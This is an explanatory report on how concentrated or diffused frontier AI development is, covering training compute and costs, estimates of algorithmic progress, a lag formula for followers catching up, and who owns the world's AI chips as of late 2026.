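# Concentration and diffusion in the development of advanced AI: costs, funding and social restraint

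## What concentration and diffusion mean, and where AI development stands

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The frontier is the set of most capable systems that exist at a given time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains systems at or close to it. A follower is a developer that reaches a given capability after the leader. Concentration is the degree to which the ability to develop frontier systems is limited to a few organisations. Diffusion is the spread to more organisations of the ability to develop or run systems of a given capability. Both can happen at once. If followers can rebuild last year's best system cheaply while only two or three companies can pay for this year's, capabilities diffuse and the frontier stays concentrated.

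"Frontier" is a relative term and implies no fixed level of skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, places Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, but none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

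### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Training means finding good values for them. In pretraining the developer feeds the model text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the correct token would have been more likely. This goes on through trillions of tokens. A prediction takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and working out the adjustment takes about four more, which gives a common rule of thumb:

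training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Compute is computing work, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in the chips that do it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. At realistic speeds, one Nvidia H100 chip would need nearly 500 years to do this training, and 10,000 of them would need about two and a half weeks. Because chips differ so much, analysts often convert a stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

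A pretrained model can continue text plausibly, but that is some way from solving problems. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, part of what developers call post-training. The developer gives the model a task with a checkable result, such as a maths problem or a bug in a program, lets it make many attempts, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Every attempt uses compute, including the failures. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects 55% for late 2026. In the same estimate, which Qian cites in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%. The firm's analysts also put the price of a single high-quality software task for reinforcement learning above $10,000,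 according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese summary of one of their discussions.

Running a trained model, which is called inference, takes about two operations per parameter for each token. This is tiny compared with training, but it adds up when millions of people use the model all day. Better answers also cost more, because current models work through a problem at length before they reply. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 on its Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. An organisation that has a model's parameters but few chips therefore gets less out of the model. Even so, serving customers is the smaller part of a frontier developer's compute spending. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of that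 went on serving customers, according to the analysis of its stock-market filing in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of its models.

Training costs fall when computing power gets cheaper and when better methods need less of it. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a training method yields from a given amount of compute. Compute efficiency is how much performance a given sum spent on training compute yields, so it depends on both chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. If the price of computing power halves and a new method needs a third of the operations, training the same model costs a sixth as much.

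### Four layers

AI development has no single level of concentration, because it depends on several kinds of company. Chip makers supply the hardware. Nvidia is the largest, while Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Anthropic uses all three companies' products as well as AMD's. Data centre owners house and power the chips, which requires capital expenditure (capex), or money spent on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. Some owners rent capacity to other developers. Elon Musk's AI company, for example, rents capacity in its Colossus data centre to Anthropic, a competitor, under a contract with a 90-day clause for taking the capacity back.

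Developers train the models and must get the money for compute from investors or customers. They and the press usually report revenue as a run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was about $46 billion based on the second quarter of 2026, but it booked $16.3 billion in revenue over the first half of the year.

The remaining layer consists of those with access to the finished model, and the developer has almost complete freedom to decide who they are. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains that Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards and is available to all paying subscribers, and Mythos 5.2, for which organisations in security or biomedical research must apply. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's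 *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Commercial rivalry also affects access. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that OpenAI planned to stop supplying its models to a coding tool that Musk's SpaceX had bought, then signed a new agreement on 2 December.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so the developer no longer controls who uses it. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro this way; People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. Access to a model can also help others become developers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, without needing that model's parameters.

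One layer of the AI industry can be concentrated while another has many competitors. According to a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, though most of the 47 are far from the frontier. The OECD's count of developers offering the best performance at some price is more informative, and rose from 2 to 8 in about three years. But it overstates how many companies could build the most capable system, because a cheap model of middling ability can qualify.

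### Shares and lags

Most claims about concentration rest on a share of some total, and the choice of total can determine the answer. By Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold up to mid-2026. They made up 73% of the capacity for one demanding kind of inference, in which memory and the links between chips also matter, while Google's newest chips had about 14%. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives both Blackwell figures. Shares of usage can mislead even more. In one November week, the Chinese developer DeepSeek accounted for 53.5% of the tokens in a ranking by OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many companies' models. That total leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In the same month, according to OhmyNews'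 *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*, DeepSeek had to cap free use because it lacked chips and data centres.

Spending on pretraining can also grow while its share of compute falls. That share may have shrunk to a tenth of its former size, but Anthropic's annual spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to a pace of nearly $40 billion in late 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). A small share of the later figure can exceed the entire 2023 budget.

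The other common measure is lag, the time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, shows how to compute it. He takes the date a model's weights became public and its score on an index that keeps a common scale over time, then finds the first publicly available proprietary model with at least that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, which was the lag at release. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model out, the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag changes with the date of measurement, a figure quoted without that date is of little use.

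Raschka's method covers only public models, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The measured gap also depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one went from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had only announced its weights and not yet released them. Without that model, the gap was 26 points. Such differences help explain why estimates of the lag in late 2026 range from about three to nine months.

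### The field in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are at the frontier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google released Neon on 18 November, completing a Gemini 4 series that also includes Carbon. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of company announcements, gives these dates. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an Indian newspaper's list of recent models, also includes the OpenAI and Google releases. Meta is close behind with its Muse models. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The main Chinese followers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI with its GLM models, Alibaba with Qwen4-Max,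 and Tencent with Hy4. Tencent acknowledges that it still trails in research-level mathematics and long coding tasks, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Among American followers, Amazon has the strongest open-weight model, Ergo, which is about six months behind on Raschka's measure, and SpaceX develops the Grok models, which it acquired with Musk's xAI.

Which developers lead is much more settled than their order. Fable 5.2 ranks first of 74 models in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, but at a setting that costs $26.54 per task. At the next setting down, the leaders tie at 62, according to the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test built around commercially valuable work such as chip design and finance. In the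 previous generation, OpenAI's model led in mathematics and Anthropic's in software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. First place also changes hands quickly. Gemini 4 Carbon took it from Claude Opus 5.5 at the end of October, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026), and lost it to Fable 5.2 within about two weeks.

### A few large projects or many close together

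Some observers expect this group to shrink. Patel (2026) gives the reasoning in *Dylan Patel*, a podcast interview with the SemiAnalysis analyst. Compute is scarce, and the companies that earn the most from each unit of it can outbid everyone else. With more compute they train better models, which earn them still more. On this view, Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable compute by 2028, and AI systems that improve themselves would add to the concentration. Anthropic's accounts give some support to the first step of this argument, since its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That higher revenue will then lead to more compute and better models in a repeating cycle is a forecast, and the interview left open whether any force could counter it.

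The opposite view is that many developers will stay close together, with none able to pull away. Its supporters point out that methods spread, the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls, and customers can easily switch models. A leader who cannot charge much for being three months ahead will struggle to pay for the next, larger training run. The OECD's finding that models stay on its price-performance frontier for only a few months is consistent with this view. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026), an investment research report, describes the same worry among investors but disagrees with it. It argues that use generates data that improves the leaders' products, and that scale and accumulated know-how lower their costs. It concedes that widely adopted open models at or near the frontier would undermine its case.

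As of late 2026, the evidence fits a mixture of concentration and diffusion, with three or four companies at the top and a larger group some months behind. Whether the field counts as concentrated depends on what a leader can do with those months. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this in an older debate.

Either outcome also depends on whether society allows it. Restraint is a decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that someone has the means and a reason to develop. Pacing is milder and means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping development. Restraint could affect the large projects, for instance if public opposition blocks new data centres, a risk that Morningstar names. It could equally limit diffusion. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed that developers obtain approval before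 sharing frontier models abroad, and the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes both governments as taking early steps towards some control of open-weight models, though the Chinese draft would automatically approve open-source technology.

The more organisations are able to develop advanced AI, the more of them must act carefully to keep it safe, and the more must agree before anyone can slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese companies allows. Qian, who quotes him, doubts that any lead would feel large enough, since nobody she asked in Washington could name a figure. Concentration makes agreement easier, but it also gives a few executives, and the American and Chinese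 governments above them, power over systems that everyone else may come to depend on. Diffusion weakens that power but gives more people access to dangerous capabilities. Concentration also affects prices. Competition among developers has helped to cut the quality-adjusted price of language models by nearly 80% since January 2024, according to the OECD's index, and a company that controls chips, data centres and models could reverse some of that fall by favouring its own products. Countries without their own developers can still use the technology, but at prices and on terms that foreign suppliers set.

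## How falling training costs spread capabilities without closing the gap

In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to correctly label 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. By 2021, it cost $5. Language models also became cheaper to train. The compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which collects these figures, explains why the leading developers may keep their advantage even as training costs fall.

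### From money to performance

Their framework has two steps. A developer invests i dollars in training compute, and the state of hardware determines how many operations that money buys, which is the compute budget b:

b = f_h(i)

The developer's methods then determine how well a system trained with that budget performs:

p = f_a(b)

Putting the first equation into the second gives performance as a function of money:

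p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the price performance of hardware and f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Both improve with time, so the same input gives a higher output a year later. Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean something directly measurable, such as a language model's error in predicting text. Capabilities are what a system can do in practice, such as writing a working program. They depend on performance but can appear quite suddenly as it rises.

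On a graph of performance against investment, cheaper chips or better methods shift the curve to the left, so reaching any given level of performance costs less. This is called the access effect. The new curve is also higher at any given budget, so the same money buys a better system, which is called the performance effect. Both effects come from the same shift, so they occur together, at least as long as more compute still improves performance.

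Pilz and colleagues illustrate the result with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can build a system with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor builds one first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has a much better system, so the order of the three has not changed even though all of them have capability X.

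The gap in capability between the leader and the follower also stays the same if capability rises with the logarithm of compute, as it roughly does in the data on language models below. If the leader's budget is R times the follower's and both use the same chips and methods, the leader is ahead by k × ln R, where k is the capability gained per unit of log compute. Efficiency gains don't change this lead, because they multiply both developers' compute by the same factor, which cancels.

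### How long a poorer follower needs

A short calculation turns the gap into a lag. It is an illustration and does not come from Pilz and colleagues. The leader reaches a capability today by spending B on training, and the follower has only B/R to spend. Each year the cost of that capability falls by a factor g and the follower's budget grows by a factor h. After t years the capability costs B/gᵗ and the follower can spend (B/R) × hᵗ. The two amounts are equal when (g × h)ᵗ = R, which gives

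t = ln R / (ln g + ln h)

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget has R = 100. An appendix to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts yearly gains at about 3x from algorithms and 1.3x from hardware, so g is about 3.9. These rates come from the prices of running models, so applying them to training is an approximation. If the follower's budget grows 2.4-fold a year, the lag is 4.61 / (1.36 + 0.88), or about 2.1 years. The hardware figure has little effect on this result. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a long-run rate of 1.5x a year for compute per dollar, and using that instead shortens the lag to 1.9 years.

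The formula omits the leader's later spending because the target is fixed, but that spending determines how far ahead the leader is when the follower reaches the target. With costs falling at the same pace, the lag depends on how fast each budget grows. If both grow at the same rate, R stays at 100 and every new capability reaches the follower 2.1 years late. If the leader's budget grows fourfold a year while the follower's still grows 2.4-fold, R rises to about 280 within two years, and whatever the leader achieves then reaches the follower 2.5 years late.

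The formula can also be used to find R from a known lag. For a lag of four months, R is (3.9 × 2.4) to the power of one third, or about 2. Estimates published in late 2026 put the lag at three to nine months, which implies an R between 1.7 and 5.4. A follower that is four months behind must therefore have about half the leader's training budget, or have used something other than independent training, such as distillation or building on an open-weight model. For Chinese developers short of chips, the second explanation looks more likely, unless methods improve much faster than threefold a year.

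### How fast methods improve

That rate is the least certain number in the calculation. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year.

The low figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and several co-authors, who found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months in language models released between 2012 and 2023. That is an efficiency gain of close to 3x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, gives a range of roughly 2x to 6x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post, compares the 2024 estimate with Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x and a figure of 3x from research on inference prices. The price research supports the 2024 estimate less than the match suggests, because it concerns the cost of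 running models rather than training them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6x by a different method. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that link the tests. They then assumed that

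capability = k × ln(training compute) + quality

where quality stands for everything that makes compute go further. Finding k requires models that differ in compute and in little else. Only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and quality at the frontier rose by 0.297 a year. A rise of that size has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Everything hinges on k, and twelve models are a thin basis for it. Llama 2 alone implies 4x a year and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20x. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

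The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the post finds the smallest training run that had reached each score by each date, and measures how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across scores is 16x a year, and a weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, is about 60x. Results for individual scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x, too wide a range to be a credible measurement of one underlying rate. The post's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

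A pair of Alibaba models illustrates such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so higher inference costs offset part of the savings on training. A critic commenting on MIRI's post added that developers increasingly tune models to the tests and that test questions find their way into training data, both of which would exaggerate the progress. The critic still agreed that 3x is too low for followers.

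MIRI measured catch-up, or how quickly a follower can repeat an existing achievement with less compute. Unlike the leader, a follower knows from the start that the goal is attainable and can use a model that has already reached it to produce training data. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how fast the frontier's own methods improve, so they left out models known to be distilled. Much of the difference between 6x and 60x may come from this difference in what they measured.

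Estimates of algorithmic progress also have statistical problems. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains how the result depends on the chosen level of performance. If the level is easy to reach, early developers could have reached it just by adding compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. If it is hard, early methods might have needed almost unlimited compute, so better methods seem to have contributed nearly everything. Whitfill (2025), in *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, points out that when the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, some of the methods' contribution is attributed to compute and the estimate comes out too low. It comes out too high when the best methods belong to developers with little compute.

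Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece that surveys these estimates, gives a rate of about 10x a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, but warns that this answer might change from one day to the next. The table below repeats the earlier calculation for each rate, still with hardware at 1.3x and the follower's budget growing 2.4x a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Basis | Lag with 1/100 of the leader's budget | Budget ratio R for a four-month lag |
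|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 2.1 years | 2.1 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 1.6 years | 2.7 |
| 10x | Epoch AI | 1.3 years | 3.1 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 1.2 years | 3.7 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 0.9 years | 5.7 |

A twentyfold difference in the assumed rate changes the lag by little more than a factor of two, because the rate enters the formula as a logarithm. Even at 60x, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget needs more than ten months to catch up, and one four months behind needs over a sixth of the leader's budget. The 16x and 60x figures also include gains from training on other models' outputs, so they don't show that followers can keep up through independent training.

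### Better methods, larger scale and better data

All of these estimates treat an improvement as a multiplier that is the same for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 estimate implies a gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. To find its sources, they trained small language models with individual improvements removed, such as better optimisers and better ways of encoding word order. Together, the changes they tested yielded a gain of less than 10x.

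Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, which almost all language models now use. This gain grew with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a gain of about 350x from the switch and about 3,360x from all the improvements together, or 2.1x a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny training run, the total might be only 20x over a decade, which is less than the gain from better hardware.

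In Pilz and colleagues' framework, the curve therefore gets steeper as it moves, so a rich developer gains more than a poor one from the same published idea. The effect is presumably small for a company with a third of the leader's budget and large for a university group with a ten-thousandth of it. The evidence is still modest, because the largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude in compute.

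Data may matter more than any of these changes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han compared advances in model design between 2019 and 2025 with those in training text. The text went from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted to far larger collections filtered by programs that predict which pages will improve a model. The simplest interpretation, which they call naive, is that better data brought most of the progress in pretraining.

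How much this helps followers depends on whether they can get the data. Anyone can download open datasets, but OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI. Efficiency gains from purchased data spread only to developers who can also pay for it or who can copy the resulting model's outputs.

### Compute against know-how

The framework so far assumes that everyone has the same methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how far that is from the truth. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated this regression:

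ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The score y is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which allows for scores flattening out near 0% and 100%. The period term measures what all developers gained over time. The developer term measures what one company's models have in common beyond their compute, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

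The estimate for β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Dividing any other term by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. The term for the last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. A developer in that period therefore needed about 7.5 times less compute for a given score than one in the first period, which ended in September 2023. The midpoints of the two periods are roughly twenty months apart, so the compute needed fell by a little over 3x a year, close to the 2024 estimate.

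Differences between developers are larger than this shared progress. The most efficient developers got up to 61 times as much from their compute as the small developers used as the baseline. Microsoft was near the top at 60.5x, while DeepSeek, despite its reputation for thrift, was at 2.3x. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, which suggests that even the companies with the best methods cannot reliably repeat their successes.

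At the frontier, these factors matter much less. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two models, far more than the shared gain of 7.5x. Their summary figure of 80–90% comes from this comparison and applies only to the top models. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models.

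Know-how matters most at lower capability levels. The compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold once small developers are included. This access effect is much faster than any decline at the frontier. Some of it may depend on other developers' compute, however. Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" among a company's private advantages, and Epoch AI mentions Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic training data can do. If a larger model generates the training data, the regression counts only the compute used to train the smaller model.

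These results support the framework for the years they cover, but they do not carry over easily to late 2026. The data end in March 2025 and leave out models that reason before answering, which now make up the frontier. The compute figures cover training on text and omit most of the reinforcement learning that has since become a large part of developers' work. The compute figures for the big proprietary models are also outside estimates, though the main pattern held when Mertens and colleagues removed those models. GPT-4.5 already scored 85% on MMLU-Pro, so the test could hardly register later gains, and it does not test long software projects. On a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was faster, at 11x, and the variation within companies rose to 186x, but compute still explained about three quarters of performance at the top.

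### Where the framework breaks

Pilz and colleagues name several conditions under which the leader's advantage shrinks or grows regardless of how fast costs fall. One is a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody has gained much from better ones since. Once the leader is near such a ceiling, extra compute adds almost nothing while costs keep falling for everyone else, so followers catch up. The ceiling can also be a practical one, as with a voice control that only needs to recognise twenty commands and gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. How close advanced AI is to a ceiling depends on the task. It may already be near one for summarising emails but surely isn't for finding new drugs.

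In contests such as share trading, lawsuits and the market for entertainment, by contrast, the reward depends on being better than a rival, and a tiny edge can win most of it. Two developers could therefore be weeks apart on every index and still earn very different amounts. Thresholds have a similar effect. If a job requires a certain level of reliability, the first developer to reach it has that market to itself until another does. Early profits and customers' reluctance to switch may extend the advantage after the performance gap has closed.

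Unequal access to new methods is the most damaging exception, because the gap stays constant only if falling costs help leaders and followers equally. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, information leaks, or someone else has the same idea. Some leaders also design their own chips and get them earlier and more cheaply than their customers do.

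The lag formula can include such an advantage as a multiplier on R. Private methods worth a factor of 10 would add about a year to the lag in the first example, for as long as the leader kept them secret. If the follower has better methods than the leader, R is divided by the follower's advantage instead. Evidence from Mertens and colleagues suggests that some developers could make up for a large shortfall in money this way, at least for small models.

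The example with the large investor, the company and the individual also assumes that each budget stays constant and that nobody uses a system someone else trained. In practice, followers can download or copy systems they could not afford to develop, which shortens the lag. But the leaders have raised their spending much faster than everyone else, and each increase in R lengthens the lag.

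## What it costs to stay at the frontier, and how many developers can pay

Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $40 million if we count electricity and the value that the hardware lost during the final training run, or $800 million if we count the price of buying all that hardware instead (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*).

### What goes into the cost of a model

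AI chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more for the same money. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware keeps about 72% of its value after a year, and they charge each training run for the loss that occurs while it lasts:

hardware cost of a run ≈ value at the start × fraction of a year in use × 0.32

(The factor is 0.32 rather than 0.28 because the hardware loses value fastest at the beginning.) A three-month run therefore costs about 8% of the hardware's value at the start of the run. The developer can use the chips for something else afterwards, so this amortised cost is the right figure for judging whether a model earns back its expense. But somebody has to pay the full price first, so for a newcomer that could not rent, the barrier was much closer to $800 million than to $40 million. Renting at public cloud prices would have cost about twice the amortised figure on average.

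AI chips make up 44% of the amortised cost of a typical final run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between them 17% and electricity 9%. These figures exclude staff and all work before the final run. Cottier and colleagues also estimated those costs for four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3). Experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning and evaluation bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. When staff and this extra compute are included, hardware accounts for 47–64% of the cost of development, research and engineering staff for 29–49%, and energy for 2–6%.

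A follower who already knows which approach works can avoid some of the leader's failures, so part of the leader's cost comes from going first. Nobody outside the companies knows how large that part is, and a range from 1.2 to 4 is consistent with almost any answer. The staff share is also uncertain. For most of the models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor named on the research paper spent a fifth of their working time on the project and earned about $330,000 a year, including company shares. OpenAI named 25 contributors for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4, but staff made up a similar share of both budgets because hardware costs rose just as steeply.

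The estimates exclude data centre buildings and the purchase of training data. Electricity is cheap compared with the chips, but Cottier and colleagues warned that regulatory and practical obstacles to getting enough of it could hold developers back.

### From single runs to yearly budgets

The amortised cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9) across 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive at release. At that rate, the cost would rise from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 to about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to afford frontier models. Amodei expected spending to rise even faster, and in 2024 he spoke of runs costing close to $1 billion that year.

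Public evidence on individual runs has become thin since then. Outsiders have speculated that GPT-5, released in 2025, cost around $1 billion. A developer's total compute bill is now more informative than the cost of a final run, because so much compute goes into reinforcement learning and research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much. Anthropic's compute bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, and its quarterly bill reportedly doubled from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026.

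These bills include the cost of serving customers, so they are not comparable with the $40 million for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses 7% of its compute for pretraining, the share SemiAnalysis projects for OpenAI and Anthropic together in late 2026, then roughly $3.5 billion of its $50 billion a year goes to pretraining, spread over several models and many experiments. A billion-dollar run on the old trend line would fit easily into that pretraining budget, but it would be a small part of what OpenAI pays to stay at the frontier.

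A developer needs a large budget to compete at the frontier, but the money does not guarantee success. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, published in the newsletter Second Thoughts in spring 2026, put the cost of a cutting-edge model at several billion dollars and counted only five companies that had been able to spend that much. It judged that three of the five, including Meta and Musk's xAI, had spent the money without success.

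### Who uses the world's AI compute

The leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data centre power capacity, which converts to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 11–14% of the compute in operation. Epoch AI rounds this to 10–15%. The other figures are less certain.

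| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo and a known Amazon site |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Two known data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | probably under half of Google's 4 million in operation | Google's statement that half its compute goes to its cloud business |
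| Meta's AI division | an unknown part of the 2.3 million Meta owned, plus some rented | Outside estimates of an even split in mid-2025 |

Together, the five probably had less than half of the world's operational compute. Google and Meta use many of their chips to rank adverts and posts, and Google rents others to customers. The rest of the world's compute is used to run open-weight models, train smaller developers' models, or work on images, biology and robotics. The table slightly understates OpenAI's position because it leaves out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which would add about 25% to OpenAI's total.

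So the chips for another frontier developer exist, and the obstacle is outbidding their present users. This becomes harder if the leaders keep growing faster than the supply. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it credits with 15–20% of the total at the end of 2025. Suppose they start with 20% between them and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share after t years is

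share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The two companies' share of all AI compute doubles when (4/3)ᵗ = 2, which takes ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years. Epoch AI rounds this to two and a half. After five years the two companies would be using more than 80% of all AI compute.

The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, but two years are a short record, and the leaders' share of supply cannot exceed 100%. Once they use most of the supply, they can expand only as fast as chip production does. To keep quadrupling, they would then need the whole industry's capital spending to more than double each year from a level near $1 trillion. A slowdown at that point would stop the budget ratio R from rising, which would help followers. Even before then, everyone else's compute would more than double each year on average in this example, because the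 total stock triples annually even as their share of it shrinks.

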